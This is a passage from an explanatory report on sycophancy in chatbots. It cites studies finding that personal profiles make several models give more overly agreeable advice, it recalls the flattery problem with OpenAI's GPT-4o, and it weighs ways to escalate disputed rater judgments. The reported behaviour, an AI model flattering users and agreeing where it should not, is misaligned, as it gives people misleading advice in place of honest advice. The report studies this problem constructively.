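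Personalisation can also bring back the flattery that OpenAI was trying to remove. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) recorded two weeks of chatbot use by 38 students for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without information about each student. Adding a profile based on the student's conversations raised the measure of overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly.

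Any earlier conversation may produce some of the effect, since Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable after synthetic conversations unrelated to the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues controlled for this by comparing matching and mismatched profiles of invented people. A matching profile placed just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, while someone else's profile had little effect. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so some models can use personal information with hardly any increase in inappropriate agreement.

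Both studies gave information about a user to models that were already trained. Neither trained a model on that user's votes, and such training could reward flattery more directly. As a precaution, OpenAI could personalise only style, such as length and warmth, and keep one standard of accuracy for everyone. It could still offer several personalities. But style and accuracy are not always easy to separate, because a user who asks for a "supportive" manner may be asking for agreement.

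### Escalating disputed cases

Developers can also escalate disputed answers to people with more time or expertise. OpenAI's promise to let testers' concerns block a launch is a form of escalation, although nobody appears to have measured whether such a policy improves models.

Escalating a dispute to a specialist works best when someone has missed a fact, because the specialist can look it up. If the raters have different priorities, the specialist can only add another set. The AI safety researchers in TASTE, for example, discussed their disagreements and agreed no more often afterwards. If the raters are guessing, much of the review effort is wasted. With three raters who each have a 60% chance of choosing A, 72% of comparisons would produce a split vote and go to review. Even if each rater correctly identified the better answer 87% of the time, 34% of comparisons would still go to review.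 Asking the same raters again before escalating would remove some of the accidental splits with little effort.

A rule that triggers a review only when raters split would also miss mistakes that raters share. If nearly everyone likes a flattering answer, no review takes place. The warning about GPT-4o came from a difference between the users in the trial and the testers who had spent longer with the model. To catch a similar problem, a company would have to compare the two groups' verdicts, even when the users almost all agree.
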